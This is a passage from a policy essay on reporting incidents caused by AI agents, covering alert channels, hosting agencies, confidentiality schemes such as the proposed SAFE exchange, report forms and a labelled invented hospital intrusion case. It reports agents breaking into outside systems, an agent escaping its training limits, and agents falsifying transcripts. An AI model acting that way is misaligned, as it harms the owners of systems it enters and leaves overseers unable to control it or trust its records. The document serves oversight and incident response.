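Staff at the American and Russian centres test their line every two hours, more than 4,000 times a year. The tests reveal broken equipment and absent staff, and they keep both sides used to hearing from each other. In 2023, after Russia had suspended New START, the treaty that generated most of the traffic, officials expected Russian notifications to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. The routine messages continued, so the line was still available for an emergency.

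But answering a test is different from answering a real alert. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, said in the Fortune story that Chinese staff picked up American test calls and thanked the callers for holiday greetings. When a subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing followed. A log of successful tests on that line would have looked reassuring, but it would have been little help in predicting how staff would handle a real alert.

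Tests of an AI channel therefore need to cover the whole route. A developer could send a mock alert, clearly marked as an exercise, on a Sunday night and measure how long the operator of the named system takes to confirm that it has the details. One such exercise would probably have exposed the daily mailbox in Canberra. The government should also test the other direction, by giving the company's lead an account name at three in the morning and asking whether any of the company's agents has used it. Testing every two hours would be excessive for a channel that may carry a few alerts a year. A short weekly test and a full exercise every few months seem enough at first.

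### Which agency should host the contact?

| Host | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security agency or national computer emergency team | Duty staff at night, contacts among the operators of essential systems | If it has ties to intelligence, senders may fear that spies will use what they report |
| AI institute | Staff who understand the models and know the developers | Often small, with few powers and little experience of emergencies |
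| Foreign ministry | Embassies, translators, authority to speak to other governments | Little technical knowledge, and a longer route to the damaged system |

In older channels, different kinds of government body send and receive the notifications. UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005* records that Britain's focal point for those regulations is a technical agency. For nuclear messages, the United States chose its foreign ministry and Russia chose its defence ministry.

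Karson and Koh would have civilians handle AI messages between Washington and Beijing, because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a dispute. China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Other cases only partly support this approach. Civilian leaders and diplomats also failed to answer in 1999 and 2001, while the Russian military has kept its end of the nuclear line staffed throughout the war in Ukraine. Standing permission to receive and pass on messages seems to matter more than whether the channel's host is civilian.

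Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a US-China incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Those staff would understand a report best. But most of the serious incidents of 2026 were break-ins, where the next step is to call whoever runs the damaged system, and national computer emergency teams make such calls routinely.

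For most countries, the cyber emergency team looks like the best host, with someone from the AI institute on call and serious messages copied to the foreign ministry. The foreign ministry should take the lead when the message comes from a rival government or when an accident could be mistaken for an attack. If the cyber emergency team belongs to an intelligence service, as Australia's does, the government should tell senders in writing what the service may do with their reports. Two agencies can also run the channel jointly. Karson and Koh note that the director of the American nuclear centre is a State Department official and the deputy is a serving military officer.

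### States without an AI institute

Most countries have no AI institute, but they can still be victims, and they don't need an institute to receive a first alert. An ordinary security officer can act on the alert if it includes the server, the time of entry and the passwords taken. The health regulations require every country, rich or poor, to have a focal point, and let each government decide how to structure it.

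Such a country will have more trouble with the next questions, like whether the agent could have left something behind that a normal search would miss. The developer's engineers can answer, but the developer is an interested party. Another country's AI institute could give a second opinion under an agreement made beforehand. The 1986 nuclear convention offers a precedent. If a country with no nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention, it can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system for it.

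The smallest states may not have a cyber team that works at night. They could ask a neighbour or a regional body to take their calls, as long as the person who answers has the home number of an official who can order a server taken offline.

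## How can reports stay confidential, and what does secrecy cost?

Before sending a frank report, a designated lead will want to know who else might read it and what they could do with it. Confidentiality covers at least four protections, and a scheme can offer one without the others, so a promise of confidentiality doesn't answer these questions.

| Protection | What it does | Who may lose by it |
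|---|---|---|
| Hiding the reporter's identity | The recipient removes names before anyone else sees the report | Investigators who need to go back with questions |
| Restricting readership | Only listed people or organisations may read the report | Anyone off the list who has the same flaw |
| Barring use against the reporter | Regulators, prosecutors or plaintiffs may not rely on the report | Victims with a claim, and the regulators themselves |
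| Exemption from public-records and competition law | Journalists cannot obtain the report on request, and rivals may exchange it lawfully | The public, and customers if rivals exchange more than safety findings |

An engineer who fears dismissal needs the first of these. It helps a company less. Few developers run agents by the thousand, so readers would have recognised OpenAI even if a report on the Hugging Face attack had left out its name. Companies mostly fear fines and lawsuits, and restricting who can read a report does not stop a court from ordering its disclosure.

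### What pilots get in return for reporting

People who design confidential channels for AI often start from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA, the US space agency, has run since the 1970s. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official with a pilot's licence, describes using it. He once flew through a corner of controlled airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of his instructions. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, but the controller had told him to remain clear. No harm resulted, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision another time.

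His report went to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and sends back proof of filing, according to TinyFish's newsletter article *what the evidence list actually defines*. If the FAA later pursues the violation, the pilot can show this proof and avoid the penalty. The stripped report goes into a database and NASA publishes lessons in a bulletin, both of which every pilot can read.

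The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot files a report within ten days, and it can still record the violation. The programme excludes accidents and crimes. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is closer to an accident than to a minor airspace violation, so a developer would probably get no waiver for it under the same terms. A blocked attempt to enter someone else's server would fit those terms better.

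Mitiga, a security company, puts the total at roughly 2 million reports, or about 40,000 a year over five decades. These reports can help show how things go wrong, but not how often, because people choose whether to file. A pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from filing than one who noticed something odd. A rise in reports can mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system. AI reports would have the same bias, and a developer with good monitoring could easily look worse than one that doesn't check its logs.

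### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the Linux Foundation, an open-source software nonprofit, published *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) as a request for comments. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend defences. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft with other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia announced in July.

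According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft invites developers, deployers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, with government agencies as "non-controlling observers". Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The duty would apply even if everyone had believed the target was a simulation.

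The Medicare intrusion fits these triggers well, so it is a useful test of the timetable. If OpenAI had belonged to SAFE and counted from 12 August, the steps would have fallen as follows.

| Step under the SAFE draft | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | About 12 August | Email on 10 September |
| Tell customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | Probably not triggered | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached medical records |
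| Send the exchange a confidential report | 4 business days | 18 August | No exchange existed |
| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days | 11 September | Prime minister's announcement on 23 September |
| Publish an update on repairs | 90 days | 10 November | OpenAI promised changes at an inquiry on 6 October |

Australia would have been warned four weeks sooner, and the public would have heard before the prime minister spoke. Both gains assume that OpenAI would have kept to the timetable, and the duty to publish has a large exception. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company with an open investigation and cautious legal advice can nearly always cite one of these constraints.

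Accascina notes that the SAFE draft mainly concerns security incidents, so an agent that files false visa applications through the ordinary public form might not qualify, and most harm to a chatbot's users would not qualify either. SAFE would not assign blame or punish anyone, and it cannot grant legal immunity because a private group has no power to bind courts or regulators.

TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights under the draft, yet members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent works like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. That recording would be as useful to a plaintiff's lawyer as to an engineer, and TinyFish expects companies to hold back until someone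 solves this problem.

Companies have some reason to worry that their reports will be used against them. When California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This doesn't prove that candour hurt OpenAI, because a state can get the facts in other ways. But lawyers at rival companies who read about the case will probably advise saying less. Reporting adds the most legal risk for near misses, because nobody would otherwise ask for the record of a failed attempt. After a serious break-in, a company should expect litigation and keep its logs whether or not it reports.

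The alliance is counting on security teams' existing habit of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy head of information security, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is only limited reassurance, because a SAFE report would describe what a company's own agent did to someone else, while threat intelligence mostly describes what outsiders did to the company. The companies with the most to report were also not members. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as outside the alliance on 9 October.

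Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, told Tech.eu that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of further applicants to the Open Secure AI Alliance, and that some companies and organisations might be unwelcome. Exclusions would matter for a reporting channel because a developer or victim whom the alliance turned away would still have incidents to report. In early September, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as the current request for comments. The alliance doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since.

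### Who should hold the reports?

Accascina's main complaint is that SAFE copies ASRS but has no equivalent of NASA, which receives the reports. Pilots trust ASRS because NASA is a public body that neither regulates them nor sells them anything. SAFE would have companies at its centre and include no international public institution. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control the findings, which addresses favouritism between companies but not an interest they all share.

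One such interest is regulation, since Weatherford said that with new AI laws under discussion in Washington, Nvidia was trying to "get ahead of the conversation". If so, a coalition founded partly to influence the law would also help decide what counts as an incident, which would affect how strong the case for new laws appears. This could happen without bad faith. Accascina expects any system to take on the concerns and vocabulary of its founders, and thinks the categories will be hard to change by the end of a pilot phase.

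He compares SAFE with the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. The US government set out its plan for private management in 1998, and by his account the arrangement did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. He would like institutions such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and spread its lessons from the beginning, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. This proposal only partly answers his objection. NASA reads every report it receives, but the OECD would see only what SAFE chose to pass on, so it could not tell whether something important was missing.

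An earlier proposal would have sent reports to a public body. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, the US standards agency. They chose NIST because it works closely with companies but does not regulate them. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Those who let other contributors see a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data than those who refused. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

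Giving companies data in exchange for theirs is a clever incentive, and it doesn't require anyone to waive a penalty. But the hub would have given companies little protection against enforcement. Staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, so a company's secrets could reach a prosecutor. The proposal offered only unspecified "steps" to limit retribution. The hub also wouldn't have been neutral between countries, although it would have been neutral between American companies. The FRONTIER Act would put a confidential channel in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, but would tie it to a duty to report.

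The 2024 proposal covers people who report against a company's wishes more fully than SAFE does. It called for whistleblower protection along the lines of a California bill, SB 1047, under which employers could not block disclosures to the government or retaliate for them. SAFE relies mainly on reports from organisations, whereas in aviation the individual pilot files the report. An engineer whose employer has decided to keep quiet therefore has no obvious way to report through SAFE.

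Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reports that outside researchers also lack legal protection when they test AI systems independently, and that no established body passes on what they find. The Stanford group drafted wording that developers could use to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Developers could adopt it without waiting for Congress, and they would have something to gain, since an outside researcher found the May probing of Hugging Face.

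### Sharing among rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta share safety findings under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. The agreement protects these findings mainly by limiting them to a few readers and restricting what those readers may do with them. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and finding flaws in a member's own systems. A product team that learned about a rival's unreleased model this way would not be allowed to use that knowledge to design a competing feature.

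Those limits help members comply with competition law as well as protect trade secrets. If six leading developers regularly discussed unreleased models, they could end up coordinating release dates or prices, and a competition authority would have good reason to question them. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements allow candid exchange while complying with antitrust law. These arrangements don't exempt members from that law, so they still have to keep each exchange within it.

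The agreement does not protect members from regulators or plaintiffs, and the Forum wants clearer legal protection for information sharing. That request is reasonable for findings about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, but less suitable for news that a member's agent has broken into a hospital, because someone outside the group needs to know.

The industry's two groups also separate companies that may need each other's evidence. OpenAI is in the Forum, Hugging Face is in SAFE, and Microsoft is in both. Suppose a Forum member warned the others that agents in training were hijacking accounts on model-hosting sites. Each developer could tighten its tests, but Hugging Face would learn nothing unless the rules allowed somebody to tell it. And if Hugging Face reported a suspicious account to SAFE, the developer that could identify it might not be a member. Any rule on who can read reports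 therefore needs an exception for the few identifiers, such as account and server names, that would let one party recognise its own agent in another's report.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has addressed several of these worries for American companies. It shields a company from lawsuits over sharing threat information in the way the Act prescribes, exempts such sharing from antitrust law, keeps information given to the federal government out of public-records requests, and restricts regulators' use of that information in enforcement. The Act was written for signs of cyberattack, so it would probably cover the addresses an agent used and the flaw it exploited, but an account of why engineers let a test continue is much harder to fit under it.

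The Act has also become unreliable, because the last extension the Atlantic Council reported ran only through September 2026. A company that wants to rely on it now must first check whether Congress has renewed it. Lawyers facing such uncertainty tend to recommend silence, so an AI channel should have legal protection that does not depend on repeated short extensions.

### Who pays for secrecy?

Secrecy harms victims first. A confidential exchange can work perfectly for its members while a non-member whose server was damaged keeps relying on passwords that have been stolen. Secrecy also harms developers outside the exchange. Accascina points out that people build AI wherever they can get models and computing power, so if the lessons stay inside a closed group, outsiders will keep making mistakes that the members already understand.

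The public may learn of an incident very late even when no one is bound to secrecy. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, recalls an agent called ROME that escaped its limits during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected the activity, which the team first took for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only after comparing firewall records with training records. By Flores's account, the incident appeared as an anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and the press missed it for months. A legal right to keep such reports confidential would make the public even less likely to learn of such incidents.

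Flores also doubts that offering immunity in exchange for reports, as aviation does, would work on AI companies at all. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not the pilot reports it, so the pilot has a real penalty to avoid. A developer whose agent nobody has noticed has little to fear from staying silent, and so little reason to report in exchange for immunity. Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. That is true, but in giving this answer Accascina concedes that the incentive is missing. Better monitoring by victims and compute providers would supply some of that incentive, as would penalties for concealment.

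Regulators could lose evidence if the bar on using reports is too broad. Suppose a developer tells a protected exchange everything it knows about a break-in. If the protection covers the facts as well as the report, the developer can report its worst failures first and then tell a court that the evidence is off limits. California might then be unable to bring a case. If the protection covers only the document, the state may not quote the report but can still demand the underlying logs and question the engineers. Reporting then leaves the company no worse off than staying silent would have.

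Even the narrower version is hard to apply, because an official who reads a protected report knows which logs to ask for. Aviation excludes accidents and crimes from protection, and a similar rule would suit AI. The authorities could follow up a report of an actual intrusion, but could not use a report of a near miss to begin a penalty case. Some companies would then be tempted to describe intrusions as near misses, which is another reason for a fixed rule that any entry into someone else's system counts as an incident.

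Confidentiality also gives a company that is slow to notify a respectable excuse, because its investigation may be unfinished and the details sensitive for months. OpenAI said it wrote to Australia late because its investigation was unfinished. It had no confidentiality agreement to cite, and having one would have made the delay easier to defend.

### Should confidentiality run out?

Reports could stay confidential for a fixed time, provided that confidentiality never delays the notice owed to victims. Accascina's version is "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

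The rule about victims holds up against most objections. Victims are free to call a reporter, so a company might object that telling them gives away the secret. But a developer that insisted on a non-disclosure agreement before giving details would be exploiting the victim's need for them. The developer can fairly ask the victim to withhold the description of an unrepaired flaw for a few days, provided that the warning itself comes without conditions.

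Victims may also use the notice to sue. Barring them from suing would force them to bear their losses, without their consent, so that the industry could learn. Some companies will delay or soften the notice for fear of a claim, so the duty to notify needs a deadline and a penalty. The target of a failed attempt should also get a short notice, because the agent may have found a weakness that the next one will exploit.

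A single time limit on secrecy is harder to defend for everything else. Thirty days may be too short to repair a flaw that many organisations share, and publishing the method before the repair would help attackers. Police may also need longer. Extensions are therefore unavoidable, but a public body should grant them, for a stated period and with the reasons recorded. The independent evaluators that OpenAI has agreed to let into its laboratories could advise on whether a flaw is still dangerous, but they should not make the decision because the developer chooses them.

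An expiry date could also make an engineer write more guardedly. But the four protections don't have to end together. The reporter's name can stay hidden permanently, as it does at NASA, and the bar on using the document as evidence can last as long as the document exists. The limits on who can read the report should end on a set date for the basic facts: that an incident happened, whose system caused it, what kind of organisation it affected, and what others should fix. A private victim could remain unnamed if it wished, and the engineer's own words could stay confidential.

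Near misses deserve the longest protection, because without it hardly anyone would hear of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this case in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, arguing that breaches make headlines but nobody publishes an account of an agent that probed a boundary and failed. Often there is also no software flaw, so the usual process for publishing flaws doesn't apply. Because a near miss leaves little harm to compensate and can teach a lot, a developer could reasonably report it under permanent anonymity and a waiver of penalties, and the exchange could publish the pattern once several companies had reported it.

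## What technical detail should a report contain, and when?

News of a break-in has to go out right away, even though the developer sending it will know only part of what the victim needs. Lessons from near misses can wait until someone has written them up properly. A form helps a sender under pressure if it has fields for the right information. A software-flaw report, which OpenAI's Medicare email resembled, has no obvious place to describe what an intruder did.

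### What existing forms cover

Providers of high-risk systems in Europe have a draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025). The Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. This second form follows the Code of Practice's list of facts, found in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

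The OECD wants a common format for all countries. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept 29 of 88 criteria from four existing sources, seven of which are mandatory. The mandatory criteria include a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the system's connection to it. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European and OECD approaches with one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), then drafted their own template.

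| | European Commission, high-risk form | European Commission, Code of Practice | Perset and colleagues, OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew it had to report | Start and end, or best approximations | Date of occurrence | Start, detection and end |
| System | Registration, serial and batch numbers; software version | Model involved | Context of use, autonomy, interaction with other systems | Model name and version, autonomy, connected tools |
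| Who suffered | Estimated number of users | Victim or affected group | Groups such as children or businesses | Users and non-users, counted separately |
| Cause | Likely cause first, root cause in the final report | Chain of events first, root cause by the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Suspected factors, chosen from a list |
| Containment | Actions taken, further investigations planned | Actions taken or planned, advice to authorities | A section for actions and other information | No separate box |

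All four cover the time of the incident, the system involved and the harm. The template from Sidhu and colleagues has a box for safeguards and mitigations "relevant to the incident", but none for what the company has done to stop the incident. This is surprising, because the recipient will probably ask first whether the system is still active.

The Commission's high-risk form looks adapted from one for physical products. It has a box for a serial or batch number, which an agent in a training run doesn't have. The box for the number of users affected is a worse fit. The correct answer for the Medicare intrusion would have been zero, since nobody at Services Australia was using the agent. A form for break-ins has to count the people whose data or services the agent touched, even if they have never used AI.

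The forms differ most on causes because their designers want reports for different purposes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a report could support a full causal analysis, identify cases worth investigating, or help an authority spot patterns. CSET proposes that reports include model documentation and datasheets, which suit the first purpose. The OECD framework suits the third, since anyone can use it and countries can compare the results. The draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) issued with its form aims to align with the OECD framework wherever possible, but that framework's 29 criteria are of little use to an official waiting to hear about a break-in.

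The first page of the European Commission's high-risk form is the most useful part for that official. On it, the company marks the report as initial, follow-up or final, gives the expected date of the next one, and lists other authorities it has already told. The company can also close a case as "non-reportable", so it can report a suspicion early and withdraw it later. The form for general-purpose models may lack some of this. The law firm act legal comments in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field for the report's stage.

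### Reporting in stages

Europe already has a staged reporting system for cyber incidents. Its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (European Union, 2022), gives organisations such as hospitals and power companies 24 hours after learning of a significant incident to send an early warning. Where applicable, they must indicate whether they suspect a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

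Within 72 hours of learning of the incident, the organisation updates the warning and adds a first assessment of severity and impact. It also sends any indicators of compromise it has, which are traces, such as a network address or a file name, that others can search for in their own systems. The authorities may request an intermediate report. A final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. *Incident reporting*, a compliance guide, lists the final report's contents as a detailed description of the incident, its severity and impact, the likely threat or root cause, the repairs made and under way, and any effects across borders. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of ending its response.

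The early question about other countries is worth copying, because it makes the sender think about foreign victims before all the facts are known. But NIS2 requires the organisation that suffers the incident to report it, and a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system knows different things from the victim. A hospital that finds an intruder can see that appointments have moved, but may not know who moved them. The developer has the agent's address and a list of its commands, but cannot see how they affected the hospital's patients. An AI alert should therefore include the indicators of compromise from the start, while the assessment of harm can wait until the victim has investigated.

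In the first few hours, a developer can usually tell which run was involved, when it reached the outside system, which account or address it used, and whether the run has stopped. It can only guess how much the agent read or changed. It should leave the cause blank, because an early theory can mislead the victim's engineers.

After 72 hours, the developer should know most of the agent's commands, the files it copied and the passwords it obtained. The developer will still be estimating how many people were affected and working out how the agent got past the limits of its test. The first report under the European Commission's Code belongs at about this stage. It must identify the victim, describe the chain of events and give the evidence of the model's involvement. The Code's deadlines of two to fifteen days are reasonable for informing a regulator, but a hospital would need the information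 sooner.

By day 30, when SAFE's draft would also require a preliminary public report, the developer should be able to explain the technical route and confirm the damage with the victim. It may still not know why the model acted as it did. A final report should be allowed to leave that question open, as long as it describes what the investigators tried. If the report has to give an answer, the developer will be tempted to present its best guess as the root cause.

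The final report should also give the number of similar runs, because one intrusion in a thousand agent runs would be much more worrying than one in a billion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* explains that incident counts cannot measure risk without figures on how widely people use a system. In California, for example, companies testing self-driving cars must report collisions, and the state also records the miles driven.

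### Marking doubt and correcting mistakes

The template by Sidhu and colleagues has reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. These labels are simple enough to use at night and should apply to every important fact. When a fact is marked "known", the sender should say whose records support it. An estimate should be a range, since "between 40 and 400 records" gives the victim a better idea of the work ahead than "about 200".

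The statement "We have found no evidence" can mean that engineers searched the relevant logs and found nothing, or that they have not searched them yet. OpenAI's mistaken assurance to Services Australia about credentials was worded this way. The reporting form should include a field for what the engineers searched.

Errors like that are inevitable if alerts go out quickly, so the form needs a line for changes since the last report, with the old value still visible. A correction that changes what the recipient should do must not wait for the next stage. If a developer learns at midnight that its agent took a password after all, someone should phone the victim immediately and send the written correction afterwards.

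Sidhu and colleagues propose that the receiving body give each incident a reference number, so that later reports can be linked to the first. An alert that goes to a hospital, two governments and a cloud company could collect four different numbers, so the developer should put its own number on every copy. The researchers also note that "end date" can mean either when someone fixed the system or when the harm stopped. For a break-in, the form should have separate dates for when the agent stopped and when the passwords it took stopped working.

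### Evidence that only an AI incident produces

The report should give the model's exact version, any later training, the standing instructions and the safeguards in place. A model's name alone does not identify the system that caused the incident, because a company may run the same model with different tools and with its safeguards on or off. The glossary to the European Commission's Code treats these as different versions. The Medicare agent ran on an internal model, so tests of a public version might not have shown the same behaviour.

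An agent's tools and permissions determine how much damage it can do. The report should list whether the agent could browse the web, run code, send messages or use stored passwords, and distinguish the access the company meant to allow from the access the agent actually had. Sidhu and colleagues recommend a timestamped record of changes to tools, safeguards and approvals. Such a record would show, for example, that someone opened a network connection two days before an intrusion.

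The action log is the most useful evidence and the easiest to lose. It should cover the agent's inputs and outputs and each command, with times. The company should preserve it before trying to explain the incident, and the Code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. Sidhu and colleagues also want logs in a form that reveals tampering, which matters because METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. Investigators should check the log against network records that the agent could not edit and the victim's logs.

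Some companies may lack such records. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published policies of eleven developers and found that only about half described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents, though the developers' internal practice may be better. The team's own monitoring guidelines begin when a company deploys a system, which would leave out the training and test runs behind the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions. Developers should therefore apply the same guidelines to internal runs.

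Stopping one agent may not end an incident, because others may be working with it, as in the Hugging Face attack. An alert should give the number of copies or similar runs, how many have stopped, and whether any share passwords, storage or messages with the agent that broke in. Neither European form in the table nor the template by Sidhu and colleagues has a field for this information.

Reproducing the behaviour is harder than reproducing an ordinary software fault, because the same model can act differently when given the same task twice. If an agent breaks in once in every hundred runs, there is about an 82% chance that twenty reruns will include no break-in. The report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the result. Engineers should rerun the task in a sealed copy of the environment, since rerunning it on the victim's live system would be another intrusion.

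There may also be no patch like the ones software companies issue to repair a flaw. A developer can retrain a model to make bad behaviour rarer, but has no sure way of showing that the behaviour is gone. The immediate remedies are usually to cut the agent's network access, remove its passwords, add a filter or withdraw the version. The report's box for repairs should distinguish these, because a filter on one product does not affect a copy running elsewhere. If the model's weights are public or stolen, the developer cannot withdraw the model.

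Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell and colleagues that could structure the final account of causes. It distinguishes three kinds of cause: faults in how the developer built the system, such as problems in its training data; circumstances, such as the tools it had or an attacker's hidden instructions; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misreading a request. An intrusion may involve all three, so a form should let the developer select more than one.

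### Who should get which details?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to sort safety information by recipient, proposes that developers tell only governments how they built a model and where people use it. They would also share information about risks, harms and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. For example, all three groups would receive an account of a system that broke into a private network, but only governments would get a list of the data centres used in training.

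Companies would report harms to one another without revealing a model's design, training methods or data. Other developers might receive reports without the reporting company's name, while governments with good security would get the full version. A company could also limit news of a dangerous capability to particular agencies. Only developers that contributed information to the scheme would receive any from it.

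The paper concerns how governments and the industry can learn about risks, and does not list victims, compute providers or the public as recipients. Its rule about contributing is fair for research findings but wrong for an urgent alert, because a small developer that has never contributed anything may be running an agent with the same fault. Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer can reveal how to make it more capable.

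| Recipient | Needs at once | Can wait | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the affected system | Times, addresses, accounts, files taken or changed, a telephone number | Full list of commands, cause | Details of other victims |
| Government | Who is affected and where, whether copies are running, what the company has done | Model version, permissions, cause, logs on request | Patient or customer records |
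| Other developers | Account and server names to search for, the kind of failure | A safe test for the same behaviour, safeguards that worked | The model's design; the victim's name, unless needed to find other intrusions |
| Compute provider | Machine and account identifiers, the period concerned, a request to keep logs | Confirmation that the account is safe | Prompts, the victim's data |
| Public | Any step people must take to protect themselves | What happened, cause, repairs | Methods that would still work |

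Ordinary reports should not include the model's weights. Nobody needs them to respond to an incident, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file is enough to recognise an exact copy. If a model gave someone dangerous biological or chemical instructions, the report should describe the kind of help and who received it, but the instructions should go only to a specialist agency that can store them safely.

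Attack methods are harder to restrict because the victim needs them. The operator of a damaged server should get the exact route the agent took, while others should get only a description of the weakness until a repair is available. The developer should name a stolen account in the alert but never include the password. It should also replace personal data with a count wherever a count is enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data, so removing names may not be enough to make a log safe to share.

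Security teams already label such limits using the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A message marked red is for its individual recipients only. Amber lets them share it with people who need to know, both in their own organisation and among its clients, while a stricter version of amber limits sharing to the organisation. Green permits sharing within a community, such as all AI developers, but not in public. Clear sets no limit. A recipient who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender.

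The labels have no legal force of their own, and a cautious sender can easily choose the wrong one. A duty officer who receives a red alert must not forward it, even to the engineer who could disable the stolen account. An amber alert can also exclude an outside supplier that runs the hospital's software, because the supplier is neither part of the hospital nor its client. The sender should state in the alert that such contractors may receive it, and label each part of a report separately so that one secret detail does not delay the rest.

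### An invented example: the hospital's booking system

The following case is invented. A developer in one country is testing whether an agent can reschedule appointments at a simulated clinic. Because of a faulty network setting, the agent reaches the internet and finds a real hospital abroad with a similar name. On Saturday 6 March, it logs in to the hospital's system with a maintenance password that someone had left in public code. The developer discovers the intrusion at 14:00 on Tuesday 9 March and sends the first alert at 16:30. All times are in UTC.

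| Field | First alert, 9 March, 16:30 | 72-hour update, 12 March, 14:00 | 30-day report, 8 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and stage | H-17, initial; next report by 12 March | H-17, update; next report by 8 April | H-17, final |
| What happened | Our test agent entered your booking system without permission (known) | It used a maintenance password from public code (known) | No change |
| Time in the system | From 01:10 on 6 March (known); end unknown | Until 03:42 on 6 March (known) | Hospital's logs agree |
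| What to search for | The agent's network address; account "maint2" | Names of two files it created | Full list of commands, to the hospital only |
| Records read | Names and appointment times (known); number unknown | 250 to 350 patients (estimated) | 312 patients (known) |
| Records changed | At least one appointment (known); total unknown | 11 appointments (known from our log) | Corrected to 12, by telephone on 15 March; our log had missed one |
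| Left behind | Unknown; we have not finished searching | A scheduled task, which the hospital has removed (known) | Joint search found nothing else |
| Still running? | This run stopped at 15:05 (known); we have paused 240 similar runs and are checking them | Two others reached the login page and failed (known) | All 240 checked; no other entry found |
| Model and permissions | Internal test model with web access and code tools (known) | Exact version; internet access was unintended (known) | Record of changes to permissions and safeguards |
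| Can we repeat it? | Not yet tried | In 3 of 20 runs in a sealed copy | In 0 of 200 runs with a new safeguard |
| Cause | Unknown | Faulty network setting (probable) | Setting confirmed; why the agent took the hospital for part of the test is unknown |
| Our repairs | Network access cut (known) | Setting corrected; safeguard in testing | Safeguard added; version withdrawn from tests with web access |
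| What you should do | Disable "maint2", keep your logs, check this week's appointments against a backup | Contact the 11 patients; replace other maintenance passwords | Keep watching for the listed addresses |
| Contact | Duty engineer, by telephone at any hour | Same number, with a named investigator | Same investigator |

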